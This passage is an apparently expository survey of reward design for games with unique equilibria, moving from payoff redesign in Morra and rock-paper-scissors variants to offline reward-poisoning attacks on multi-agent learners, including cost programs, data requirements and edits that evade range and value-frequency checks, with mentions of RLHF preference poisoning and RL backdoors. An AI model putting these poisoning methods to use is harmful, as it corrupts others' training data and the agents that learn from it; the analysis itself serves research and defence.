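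Against q, action i meets the next action, j, with probability q_j and loses c/(p_i q_j), for an average loss of c/p_i. It also wins an average of c/p_i against the action two after it, so every used action earns 0 on average. Dividing by the probabilities makes this work for any mix, because rarer pairings have larger wins and losses.

No other mix q′ on the same actions gives the row player's actions equal payoffs. If one did, the ratio q′_j/q_j would have to rise at every move around the cycle, fall at every move, or stay constant. The ratio must return to its starting value after a full cycle, so it is constant, and q′ is the same as q.

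The designer can multiply E by a positive number s and add v to every payoff. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged and makes the game's value v. The payoffs stay within the bounds if s is at most b − |v|.

### Relax and Perturb

Extended rock-paper-scissors does not depend on the original game, so switching to it could require large changes to the rewards. The designer wants the game closest to the original that passes the test. A margin handles the strict inequalities, as before, but invertibility is harder to enforce because directly requiring the smallest singular value of M to stay above zero makes the optimisation nonconvex. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem with a two-step algorithm called Relax and Perturb.

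The first step leaves out invertibility and introduces two small margins, ι and λ. The designer solves:

minimise C(R, R°) over R and v

subject to:

- (Rq)_i = v for i in I, and (pᵀR)_j = v for j in J
- (Rq)_i ≤ v − ι for i outside I, and (pᵀR)_j ≥ v + ι for j outside J
- v lies within the designer's limits
- every payoff lies between −b + λ and b − λ

The designer has already fixed p and q, so every constraint is linear in R and v. If the goal is to minimise the total absolute change to the matrix entries, the problem is a linear program. The designer adds a variable u_ij for each cell, requires it to be at least R_ij − R°_ij and at least R°_ij − R_ij, and minimises the sum of these variables.

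R′ denotes the solution. In the version of matching pennies where the row player can sit out, with ι = 0.1 and wide bounds on the payoffs, the program lowers the two payoffs for sitting out by a total of 0.2.

The second step draws a random number ε between −λ and λ and returns

R = R′ + εE.

In both R′ and E, the used actions tie against p and q, so they also tie in the sum. E has value 0, so adding it doesn't change the value of the game. No payoff changes by more than λ, so all payoffs stay between −b and b.

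The random step makes M invertible with probability 1. The determinant of M is a polynomial in ε of degree k − 1. Its leading coefficient is the determinant for E alone, which is nonzero because E has a unique equilibrium. The determinant is therefore zero for at most k − 1 values of ε, and a value drawn from a continuous range has probability 0 of being one of them.

If the target leaves any action unused, λ should also be no larger than ι, a condition that Wu's thesis omits from its guarantee. A negative ε makes unused actions more attractive and can reduce their disadvantage from ι to ι − |ε|. Drawing only positive values of ε would also solve this problem.

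The documentation for the method's software, *Zero-sum Game with Unique Nash and Minimal Modification*, gives both margins the same default value, which satisfies the condition. The software runs the second step only if M is close to singular, as measured by its condition number, which grows as a matrix gets closer to being non-invertible. If the condition number is above 100, the software keeps drawing values of ε until the condition number falls below 100.

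### How close the cost is to the minimum

As the margins shrink, the cost of the redesign approaches its lower limit. If the cost function is Lipschitz, meaning that the change in cost is at most proportional to the change in payoffs, then the gap is at most proportional to the larger margin. In the version of matching pennies where the row player can sit out, a margin of ι gives a cost of 2ι, which is 0.2 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.02 for a margin of 0.01. No redesign reaches the lower limit of 0, because leaving the payoffs unchanged leaves the tie in place.

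If the players use all their actions, no constraint involves ι. If M is also invertible after the first step and the bounds on payoffs don't interfere, the first step alone gives the exact minimum. Han and colleagues' criticism that programs of this kind are only approximately optimal therefore doesn't apply to targets that meet these conditions.

A unique equilibrium can still give players very little reason to follow it. An example in the software documentation starts with a three-action game in which every payoff is 0 and the target is to play each action a third of the time. The original game passes the first step at no cost, even though every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, the second step turns it into rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.01, at a cost of 0.06. The target is now the only equilibrium, but a player who always chooses Rock can lose at most 0.01 a round.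 A designer who doubts that players will notice such small losses should add a larger multiple of E, at a higher cost.

### Making Morra fair

In two-finger Morra, two players each show one or two fingers at the same time. If the total is even, the row player wins that many points, and if it is odd, the column player does.

| Original | One finger | Two fingers |
|---|---|---|
| **One finger** | 2 | −3 |
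| **Two fingers** | −3 | 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players show one finger with probability 7/12. The row player then loses 1/12 of a point per round on average. Suppose the designer wants a fair game with the same equilibrium.

For the value to be 0, each action must average 0 against the other player's mix. The top row, for example, requires 7R_11 + 5R_12 = 0. Together, these conditions leave only one number t to choose:

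| | One finger | Two fingers |
|---|---|---|
| **One finger** | 25t | −35t |
| **Two fingers** | −35t | 49t |

The total change is |25t − 2| + 2|35t − 3| + |49t − 4|, which is smallest at t = 4/49.

| Fair version | One finger | Two fingers |
|---|---|---|
| **One finger** | 100/49 (about 2.04) | −20/7 (about −2.86) |
| **Two fingers** | −20/7 (about −2.86) | 4 |

This change costs 16/49, or about 0.327. The resulting game is four times the extended rock-paper-scissors game for this target. M is already invertible, so the designer doesn't need the random step.

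The designer could have found a nearly optimal redesign without a program, by adding 1/12 to every payoff. This also makes the game fair and preserves the equilibrium, at a cost of 1/3. The optimal redesign costs only 2% less.

Wu and colleagues also allow a cost that weights each change by how often the players reach that cell in equilibrium:

C(R, R°) = Σ p_i q_j × |R_ij − R°_ij|.

Changes to cells outside the supports are then free. For Morra, both redesigns cost 1/12 per round by this measure, and no fair version with the same equilibrium can cost less, because the row player's average payoff has to rise by 1/12. A designer can often avoid this recurring cost when the target is pure, by keeping the target's payoff unchanged. With a mixed target, the players keep returning to several cells, and the designer pays each time they reach a changed one.

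### Balancing a five-action game

The second example adds fire and water to rock-paper-scissors. Fire beats rock, paper and scissors. Water beats fire but loses to the other three.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fire | Water | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fire** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
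| **Water** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In equilibrium, the players choose fire and water a third of the time each, and the other three signs a ninth of the time each. The designer wants them to use all five equally often.

Against an opponent who plays all five actions equally often, an action's average payoff is its row total divided by five. The row totals must therefore all be equal, and so must the column totals. The row totals are now 0, 0, 0, 2 and −2, so the sizes of the changes must add up to at least 4, whatever common total the designer picks. The designer can reach this minimum with two changes, lowering the payoff for fire against water from −1 to −3 and raising the payoff for water against fire from 1 to 3.

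| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fire | Water | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fire** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| **Water** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This also fixes the column totals. The equal mix is the only equilibrium, and the cost is 4. Under the new rule, water's win over fire counts triple.

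In a known alternative, every sign beats two others and loses to two, as in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock. A designer can get there by reversing two results, so that rock beats fire and water beats rock. Each reversal changes two cells by 2, so the total cost is 8.

The alternative has the advantage that every payoff is still −1, 0 or 1. If payoffs have to stay between −1 and 1, the lowest possible cost is 8. The payoffs for fire against water and water against fire are already at the limits, so the designer can't use those two cells to correct a row and a column at once.

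If the players randomise as intended, they reach one of the two changed cells in 2 rounds out of 25, so the cheaper redesign costs an average of 0.16 per round. Learning agents may not randomise this way in a given round. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that in zero-sum games, no-regret methods such as multiplicative weights, the family that includes Hedge, are known to converge only on average. Each player's overall frequencies approach the target, but their current mix may stay far from it, and the changed cells may come up more or less often than expected.

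Some variants do settle down. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes optimistic multiplicative weights update, whose current mix approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast if that equilibrium is unique, but the rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily slow.

### Games with several steps

A two-player zero-sum Markov game has a unique Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when every stage game has a unique Nash equilibrium, so the designer can apply the same three conditions to the matrix of Q values at each state and step. The Bellman equations connect these matrices, since each Q value is the immediate reward plus the average value of the stage game that follows.

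Solving a Markov game normally requires finding each stage game's value by maximising over one player's strategies and minimising over the other's. The designer can skip this step because the target equilibrium already specifies the strategies. They treat each value as an unknown and require every action the target uses in that stage game to yield that value. The Bellman equations are then linear, so a single optimisation program can choose all the rewards, Q values and stage-game values together.

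The random step also carries over easily. The designer adds a small multiple of the appropriate extended rock-paper-scissors game to the rewards at each state and step. Because that game has value 0, adding it doesn't change the stage games at earlier steps.

A suitable Markov game exists exactly when the two players use the same number of actions under the target at every state and step, and the limits on the total value allow some number strictly between −Hb and Hb, where H is the number of steps. The first condition applies even to states that the players would never reach by following the target.

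One could also write the Markov game as one large table, with a row or column for every complete plan. Wu's thesis rejects this because the resulting equilibrium need not be Markov perfect and the table would be too large to work with. With three states, ten steps and two actions, each player has 2^30 deterministic plans, or about a billion, while the stage games contain only 120 payoffs in total.

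Wu and colleagues also describe a backward method, which solves the stage games one at a time from the last step. This makes each program smaller but can raise the total cost. Suppose the designer needs to lower the Q values of two of the row player's first-step deviations by 2 each, and both deviations lead to the same later state, where the players have nothing left to decide. The backward method makes no change at that state because no decision there needs correcting. It then lowers two first-step rewards by 2 each, at a cost of 4. The joint program can instead lower the one later reward by 2, which reduces both Q values by the required amount at a cost of 2.

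In Wu and colleagues' scaling tests, the algorithm handled one-shot games with up to 512 actions per player, or 262,144 payoffs, in roughly 10 seconds. The tests also included Markov games of up to 512 periods.

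## When payoffs must come from a fixed list

The fair version of Morra pays 100/49 of a point when both players show one finger, which is an awkward way to keep score. In the game changer problem, Han and colleagues require every entry of the new payoff table to come from a finite list Ω, such as win, tie and lose, or the grades a school can award.

They consider only pure targets. A mixed target is harder to fit to a list because the actions a player uses must have exactly equal expected payoffs. If Morra's payoffs must be whole points, the smallest fair version that keeps the original probabilities has payoffs of 25, −35 and 49.

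### Where the lists come from

Many games allow only a few payoffs. Football leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw, and many later raised the win to three to encourage attacking play. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on two-player games in which a player's return is always +1, 0 or −1. Fixed code assigns these returns, and the code that varies between games decides only which moves are legal, what happens next and who has won. Someone redesigning one of these games could therefore change who wins, but not how much a win is worth.

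An attacker must also avoid detection. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier attacks on single learners produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in an Atari game with rewards between 0 and 1. A simple check for rewards outside the normal range catches these attacks with no false alarms. Checking against a list is stricter, since it would also catch a payoff of 2.04 in a game scored in whole points. But neither check would catch an attacker who records a win for the player who lost.

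### How many values are enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, the target is a strict Nash equilibrium if the row player's payoff there is higher than everything else in its column and lower than everything else in its row. If each player has at least two actions, the table must therefore contain at least three different values. Three are also enough. With ω₁ < ω₂ < ω₃, the designer can use this table of payoffs to the row player:

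| | Column's target action | Column's other actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's target action** | ω₂ | ω₃ |
| **Row's other actions** | ω₁ | Any listed value |

The target is then the only equilibrium as well, because strict and unique mean the same thing for pure targets in these games.

If the list has exactly three values, the target outcome's payoff must be the middle one, such as a tie when the values are win, tie and lose. The designer can't make the agents settle on a win for the row player, because the column player would already be getting its worst possible payoff and would lose nothing by switching to another action.

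In general-sum games, Han and colleagues make the target a dominant strategy equilibrium, which requires only two payoff values. At least two are necessary because each agent's target action must give it a higher payoff than its alternatives. Two are enough because each agent can receive ω₂ whenever it plays its target action and the lower value, ω₁, whenever it doesn't. If the list has only two values, this is the only payoff table that works. Under pass/fail grading, for example, each student in a group project would pass if and only if they did their own part, whatever the others did.

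Dominance is more than the designer needs, as this example from Han and colleagues shows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

The column agent always does better with Left, and Top is the row agent's only best reply to Left, so Top and Left is the only equilibrium. But Top is not strictly dominant, because both of the row agent's actions earn 0 against Right. If payoffs must be whole numbers from 0 to 3, a designer who requires Top to be strictly dominant has to raise its payoff against Right by at least 1 point, even though the chosen equilibrium is already the only one.

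Dominance has the advantage of being easy to check. Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019) prove in *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* that deciding whether a two-player game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. This is true even if all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the game is the same for both players. The result doesn't rule out an efficient way to install a unique equilibrium, since a designer can choose a game that is easy to check, for example by using dominance.

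### The cheapest zero-sum redesign

Suppose the designer has picked a target in a zero-sum game and wants to minimise the total change to the row player's payoffs. Number the listed values from lowest to highest, ω₁ to ω_m. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a value ω_k for the target cell.
2. Round every cell outside the target's row and column to the nearest listed value.
3. Round the other cells in the target's column too, but lower any that are still above ω_{k−1} to ω_{k−1}.
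4. Round the other cells in the target's row, but raise any that are still below ω_{k+1} to ω_{k+1}.
5. Add up the changes, repeat for every other possible ω_k, and keep the cheapest table.

The lowest and highest values can't be used for the target, since one has nothing below it and the other has nothing above it.

This finds the table that changes the original payoffs the least. Once the target's value is fixed, the values allowed in each cell don't depend on the other cells, so each cell can take the allowed value closest to its original payoff.

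Here is a small example in which the list is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the target is Top and Left:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | −2 |

The target isn't strict yet, because the row player gets 0 from either action against Left. The cell for Bottom and Right is free, so it stays at −2. That leaves three values to try at the target:

| Value at the target | Change at the target | Change at Bottom and Left | Change at Top and Right | Total |
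|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The designer can lower Bottom and Left to −1 or raise the target to 1. These are the two optimal solutions, each with a cost of 1. The algorithm ranks them equally, but they have different effects in repeated play. Lowering Bottom and Left doesn't change what the players receive while they comply, whereas raising the target moves a point from the column player to the row player every round.

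### Making the search faster

The algorithm needs to round the cells outside the target's row and column only once, not again for each possible target value. In a 100-by-100 game, those are 9,801 of the 10,000 cells.

For the target's column, the algorithm starts with the highest target value and works down, keeping a running total of the changes to the other cells. Suppose the list is 0 to 4 and the other two cells start at 3.2 and 1. With the target at 4, the 3.2 is rounded to 3, for a total of 0.2. Lowering the target to 3 forces that cell down to 2, for a total of 1.2, and lowering the target to 2 forces it down to 1, for a total of 2.2. When the target reaches 1, both cells have to drop to 0 and the total is 4.2.

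Once the limit has forced a cell down, each further step adds exactly the step's size to that cell's cost. The algorithm therefore only needs to count these cells and multiply by the step size, examining each cell individually only when the limit first reaches it. The same method works for the target's row with all the signs reversed.

The running time is at most proportional to

(|Ω| + |A|) × log |Ω|,

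where |Ω| is the number of listed values and |A| is the number of cells. If the designer also has to choose the target, the algorithm runs once for each cell, which multiplies the time by |A|. The designer then picks the target with the highest value after subtracting its cost.

Problems with discrete choices aren't always this easy. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who corrupts a record of which of two answers people preferred. The attacker can only flip these preference labels, and each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. Deciding whether any set of flips adds up to the required shift is NP-hard in general, because whether one flip helps depends on all the others. The game changer problem is easier because its cells depend on one another only through the target's value, and the algorithm can try every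 possible value.

Han and colleagues tested the zero-sum algorithm on several random 6-by-6 games with ten allowed values. They compared it with an integer program, a slower general method that gives every cell a yes-or-no variable for each listed value. The two methods always found the same cost, to within 10⁻⁷, and a search for all Nash equilibria found only the target. In timing tests, running time grew as predicted. These experiments support the proofs and the code, but they didn't test learning agents on the redesigned games.

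### Dominance with a fixed list

For general-sum games, the problem splits into even smaller pieces, one for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions. In each piece, the agent's target action must have a higher payoff than its alternatives, and no other entries in the table affect that comparison. The designer can solve each piece with the same running total used for the target's column, then add up the costs.

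Suppose rewards must be whole numbers from 0 to 5. In the original prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The designer can change these rewards to 3 and 2, to 4 and 3, or to 5 and 4, each a total change of 3 points. Against a defector, the agent earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and the designer can change these rewards to 1 and 0 or to 2 and 1, each a total change of 2 points. Applying one option from each set to both agents changes the rewards by 10 points in total. There are 36 such tables, including the 10-point redesign.

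With n agents, the running time is at most proportional to

(|Ω| + n|A|) × log |Ω| + |Ω| × Σ |A_−i|,

where |A| is now the number of joint actions, |A_−i| is the number of combinations of actions by everyone except agent i, and the sum is over agents. The number of small problems grows exponentially with the number of agents, and twenty agents with two actions each already give more than ten million. This growth is unavoidable if the designer has to write out the whole table, which itself has n|A| rewards.

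### Why the answer is exact

The programs of Wu et al. and McMahan et al. need a margin because, without one, the target's lead could always shrink a little further. A fixed list removes that problem. If the list contains only whole numbers, for example, "less than 3" means "at most 2". There are only finitely many payoff tables to choose from, so if any of them works, at least one working table changes the original payoffs least.

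Even an exact optimum can have a high cost. The next table shows the lowest cost of making cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma for different lists of allowed payoffs.

| Allowed rewards | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 5, with margin ι up to 1 | 6 + 4ι |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | 12 |
| 0, 5 | 26 |

The third list contains only the rewards already in the game. An attacker can reach the minimum of 12 by swapping each agent's rewards for cooperating and defecting, both against a cooperator and against a defector. Every number then appears in the table as often as before, so checking which values occur, or how often, would not reveal the change.

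A finer list of allowed payoffs lowers the cost. Making Rock the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors costs 4 if the payoffs must be −1, 0 or 1, 3 if half-points are allowed, and 2.2 if tenths are. The cost approaches 2 as the list gets finer. In repeated play, a designer may also be able to produce averages that aren't on the list by randomising between the extreme payoffs.

When the listed values are close together, the target's lead may be very small. If rewards are in cents, for example, the optimal table may leave the target ahead by only one cent, and agents who learn from noisy rewards could take a long time to notice. A designer who needs a bigger lead can change only the limits in steps 3 and 4 of the algorithm, so that each cell takes the closest listed value at least ι away from the target on the correct side. The result is still exactly optimal for that margin.

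### Markov games with a fixed list

Han and colleagues also give an integer program for two-player zero-sum Markov games that continue indefinitely, where each step's rewards count γ times as much as the previous step's. Three listed values are always enough for these games too. If the target earns ω₂ in every state, future rewards are worth the same whichever state comes next, so the designer can give ω₁ or ω₃ for deviations, just as in a one-shot game.

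Finding the minimum-cost redesign is much harder, because the reward at one state's target affects the Q values in other states. Once the designer has fixed the target's reward in every state, each remaining cell can be chosen separately, as before. But with ten listed values and twenty states, there are up to 10²⁰ ways to fix the target rewards. Solving the states one at a time isn't reliable, for the same reasons as with continuous rewards.

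The integer program also needs a margin, which is harder to choose in a Markov game than in a one-shot game. In a one-shot game, any positive margin up to the smallest gap between listed values gives the exact optimum. In a Markov game, Q values can be closer together than that gap. With rewards of 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes now and 0.9 if it comes at the next step. These values differ by 0.1, so a program with a margin of 1 would wrongly exclude a redesign that relied on that difference.

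Han and colleagues note that a small enough margin gives the exact optimum, but they don't say how small it must be. They suggest solving the program repeatedly with ever smaller margins. The designer can check a solution by solving the program again with a margin of zero. This version allows ties, so its cost can't exceed the true optimum. If the two costs are equal, the earlier solution is optimal. If the new cost is lower, the designer still doesn't know whether a lower-cost strict solution exists.

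## Poisoning a dataset so that the target is dominant

The designers discussed so far know the game and change its payoffs directly. If the agents learn from records of past play, an attacker can change the records instead. In their paper on offline reward poisoning, Wu and colleagues study an attacker who gets access to a shared dataset before the agents do, perhaps by hacking the computer that stores it or bribing the players who supplied it. The attacker edits the recorded rewards to try to make a deterministic target policy look dominant at every state and step.

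### Why separate attacks are wasteful

The attacker could try to use a single-agent method, such as the one in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, on each agent in turn. Wu and colleagues use a small game to show what goes wrong:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 earns each agent 1 more than action 2, whatever the other agent does. If the attacker wants both agents to play action 1 with a margin of 1, it doesn't need to change anything.

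A single-agent method misses this because it leaves out the other agent's action. The row agent's data then contain only rewards of 3 or 1 for action 1 and rewards of 2 or 0 for action 2. Which action looks better depends on how often each joint action appears in the dataset.

Suppose both agents played action 1 in 10 rounds and action 2 in another 10, and each of the two mixed combinations appeared in 90 rounds. The row agent's average reward is (10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.2 for action 1 and (90 × 2 + 10 × 0)/100 = 1.8 for action 2. The column agent's averages are the same. To put action 1 ahead by 1, the attacker would have to move the gap by 1.6 for each agent. Each average covers 100 entries, so the attacker would make a total unnecessary change of 2 × 100 × 1.6 = 320.

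Separate attacks can also do too little. Suppose the prisoners' dataset contains 90 rounds of mutual cooperation, 90 of mutual defection and 10 of each mixed outcome. Cooperation averages 2.7 and defection 1.4, so a single-agent method with a margin of 1 would leave the rewards unchanged. But agents who sort the rewards by joint action would find that defection yields 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, and they would defect.

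Whether an action is dominant for an agent depends only on that agent's own rewards, so the attacker can still handle the agents one at a time, as long as it distinguishes between joint actions.

The example depends on what the agents can see. Wu's thesis distinguishes agents who see only their own actions and rewards from agents who also see everyone else's actions, and the attack is aimed at the second kind. The first kind would compare 1.2 with 1.8, and the attacker would have to change those averages. Wu and colleagues say that their attack can require significantly smaller changes to the rewards than separate attacks, but they don't estimate how much smaller in general.

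### A one-shot game with average rewards

The simplest version of the attack is for a one-shot game and agents who average the recorded rewards for each joint action. Let r_i(k) be agent i's reward in entry k, and N(a) the number of entries with joint action a. The attacker's problem is:

minimise Σ |new r_i(k) − old r_i(k)| over all agents and entries

subject to:

- R_i(a) is the average of the new r_i(k) over the N(a) entries with joint action a
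- R_i(target action, others' actions) ≥ R_i(x, others' actions) + ι for every agent i, every other action x and every combination of the others' actions
- every new reward lies between −b and b

The attacker can't change which actions appear, so each N(a) is fixed and the averages are linear in the new rewards. The L1 objective adds only absolute values, which the attacker can replace with extra variables, as when changing a payoff table. The problem is therefore a linear program. It would also be one if the attacker minimised the largest single edit, but not if they minimised the sum of squared edits.

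The program has a variable for every recorded reward, but the attacker can make it much smaller by working with the averages instead. The attacker can always raise an average by only raising entries, or lower it by only lowering entries, so moving an average by 1 takes a total change of exactly N(a) across its entries. The attacker can therefore choose the new averages first and then spread each change over the matching entries in any way that respects the limits.

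Shifting the average reward of a joint action takes the least total change to the data when that joint action is rare. In the prisoners' dataset above, lowering the row prisoner's average reward for defecting on a cooperator by 1 takes a total change of 10, while raising its average reward for mutual cooperation by 1 takes 90. Both edits improve cooperating relative to defecting by the same amount when the other prisoner cooperates.

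The problem has a solution if ι is at most 2b, because the attacker can record a reward of b whenever an agent plays its target action and −b otherwise.

### Agents who allow for uncertainty

If the agents put a confidence interval of half-width ρ around each average, the attacker has to make the target dominant in every plausible game. The lowest plausible reward for the target action must beat the highest plausible reward for each alternative:

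R_i(target action, others' actions) − ρ ≥ R_i(x, others' actions) + ρ + ι.

Wu and colleagues compare this to a method for bandit problems, in which a single learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The method drops an option once the upper bound on its reward falls below the lower bound on another option's reward.

If ρ is 0.5 and ι is 1, the gap between the two averages has to be 2 instead of 1. Making cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma then requires changing the averages by 14 in total instead of 10. The value of ρ can differ between joint actions. The attacker's problem is still a linear program, and it has a solution if ι ≤ 2b − 2ρ for every joint action.

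The agents also know that every reward lies between −b and b, so they can cut off any part of an interval outside that range. In a one-shot game, these cut-offs don't affect the attack, because one interval can't lie strictly above another if its lower bound is −b or the other's upper bound is b.

In their appendix, Wu and colleagues nevertheless represent the cut-offs with extra variables that have no upper limit. As printed, the program can satisfy every dominance constraint by making these variables large instead of editing rewards. An implementation of the attack should use the simpler inequality above.

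### Games with several steps

In a Markov game, agents compare Q values, so uncertainty about later rewards and transitions builds up from the last step to the first. The attacker keeps track of it with a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each Q value. At the last step, H, these are just the ends of the reward interval:

L_i,H(s, a) = R_i,H(s, a) − ρ

U_i,H(s, a) = R_i,H(s, a) + ρ

At each earlier step h, the attacker adds the worst or best plausible future:

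L_i,h(s, a) = R_i,h(s, a) − ρ + min over plausible P of Σ P(s′) × L_i,h+1(s′, target)

U_i,h(s, a) = R_i,h(s, a) + ρ + max over plausible P of Σ P(s′) × U_i,h+1(s′, target)

Here P gives the probabilities of the next state. It is plausible if its total distance from the frequencies in the dataset is at most a second half-width, which the attacker can't change. The future terms assume that everyone follows the target from the next step on, which is reasonable because the attack makes the target dominant at those steps too.

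The dominance constraint now applies at every state and step:

L_i,h(s, target action, others' actions) ≥ U_i,h(s, x, others' actions) + ι.

Wu and colleagues prove by induction that this is enough. In any plausible game, the last-step Q values lie between L and U. If the Q values at one step lie between their bounds, so do those at the step before. The target action therefore dominates the others by at least ι in every stage game of every plausible game, which makes the target the only equilibrium.

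Although the bounds are computed backward, the attacker chooses all the edits in one program, as a designer does for a known Markov game. The difficulty is that this program contains a minimum and a maximum over P, which are themselves optimisation problems. Wu and colleagues handle these with linear programming duality. Finding the maximum over P is a small linear program. Its dual is a minimisation problem, and every feasible solution of the dual is at least as large as the maximum in value. The attacker can therefore add the dual variables to the main program and solve for them along with the edits, and U will always be a valid upper bound. The same method works for L with the signs reversed.

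The program may change the rewards more than necessary. In their conference slides, Wu and colleagues describe the comparison of L and U as a sufficient condition for dominance, but the two-step prisoner's dilemma shows that it isn't necessary. A prisoner facing a defector reaches the same second-step state whatever it does. The reward there is uncertain, but it is the same after either action, so it cancels out when the actions are compared. The program instead uses the lowest plausible value after cooperation and the highest after defection. If the transitions are known, ρ is 0.5 and ι is 1, the program requires the average first-step reward for cooperation to exceed that for defection by 3, although 2 would be enough.

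Converting the problem to a linear program makes the attack even more conservative. The conversion ignores the cut-offs at −b and b, and it limits the error in each transition probability separately rather than the total error. Both simplifications add games that the attack has to cover, so any solution still works, but it may require larger changes to the rewards. Wu and colleagues state that the original problem can be written as a linear program, but their proof covers only this stricter version. With several steps, the cut-offs can make the set of allowed rewards non-convex, and a linear program can't represent such a set exactly.

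### What the attacker doesn't need to know

The attacker does not know the agents' learning algorithms, but assumes that each agent's policy solves some plausible game and that the agents will play a dominant strategy equilibrium with margin ι if there is one. Even if one agent averages the rewards and another assumes the worst about them, both will choose their target actions, without needing to communicate or see each other's rewards.

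The attacker needs some idea of how wide the agents' confidence intervals are. Overestimating the width is safe because wide intervals contain narrow ones, but it can require larger changes to the rewards and may leave the attacker's problem without a solution.

Wu and colleagues check these assumptions against a family of algorithms they call pessimistic-optimistic value iteration. These algorithms work backward from the last step, estimating each Q value and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty or adding a bonus. They then find a Nash equilibrium at each state. If no penalty or bonus is larger than ρ, the adjusted values are the exact Q values of a game whose rewards all lie within ρ of the averages. An attack that works in every such game will therefore work on these agents.

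This argument has a gap if the attacker relies on the cut-offs, because subtracting a penalty from a reward of −b gives a number below −b, outside the range the attacker considered. The linear program avoids the problem because it ignores the cut-offs. It is also unclear which agents the result applies to. Wu and colleagues built their family from existing pessimistic methods for two-player zero-sum games, and they knew of no provably efficient offline algorithm for general-sum games with any number of players.

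The case for the attack consists entirely of proofs. Neither the published paper nor the matching chapter of Wu's thesis reports an experiment, and an appendix to an earlier version describes code for running examples but gives no results. The attack is therefore untested on existing learning software. The theory also assumes a separate estimate for each state and joint action. But in a neural network, changing the rewards in one state can also change the estimates for similar states, so agents that use one may not end up solving any of the plausible games.

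### How much data the attack needs

More steps mean more uncertainty, and at some point the attacker can't overcome it with rewards between −b and b. We can find a safe limit by considering the most extreme attack, in which the attacker records b whenever an agent plays its target action and −b whenever it doesn't.

An agent that plays its target action can then expect at least b − ρ at each of the H steps, or H(b − ρ) in total. If it deviates at the first step, it can expect at most −b + ρ for that step and b for each of the others. The difference is

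H(b − ρ) − [−b + ρ + (H − 1)b] = 2b − (H + 1)ρ.

The attacker's problem therefore has a solution if

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for every state, step and joint action. Uncertainty about transitions drops out because, after this attack, every state is worth the same to an agent that follows the target.

The calculation relies on the agents knowing that no reward exceeds b. Without that knowledge, they could expect up to b + ρ at each later step, and the condition would become ι ≤ 2b − 2Hρ. The linear program does not account for the reward limits either, so it is certain to have a solution only under this stricter condition.

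Both conditions set a minimum amount of data, since ρ shrinks as the dataset grows. Wu and colleagues use a standard formula for the half-width:

ρ = 2b × √(ln(H|S||A|/δ) / N),

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of joint actions, N is the number of matching entries and δ is the accepted probability of error. Substituting this into the first condition gives

N ≥ 4b² × (H + 1)² × ln(H|S||A|/δ) / (2b − ι)².

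Suppose two agents with two actions each play a ten-step game with three states. Rewards lie between −5 and 5, the margin is 1 and δ is 0.05. Then H|S||A|/δ is 2,400, its natural logarithm is about 7.78, and

N ≥ 4 × 25 × 121 × 7.78 / 81 ≈ 1,163.

Each step has 12 combinations of state and joint action, and an episode provides only one entry per step. Even if the entries are spread perfectly evenly, the dataset needs 13,956 episodes. To be sure that the linear program has a solution, the attacker needs 3,844 entries per combination, or about 46,000 episodes.

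The one-shot prisoner's dilemma needs much less data. With the same values of b, ι and δ, 22 entries per joint action are enough. With only ten, ρ would be about 6.6, which is larger than b, so no edit could make cooperation dominant in every plausible game. Poisoning a dataset this small might still mislead particular agents, such as those that rely on the averages, but the attacker would have to know more about how they learn.

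The required number of entries grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A larger dataset makes the attack possible, but it also gives the attacker more entries to change.

### Why every joint action must appear

The attack also requires every joint action to appear in the dataset at least once at every state and step (full coverage), because dominance has to hold even against combinations of actions that nobody would sensibly play. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions at every state and step, and records of competent play are unlikely to include them all.

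The slides by Wu and colleagues give an example in which one joint action is missing. The table shows how often each one appears:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 4 | 10 |
| **Action 2** | 2 | 0 |

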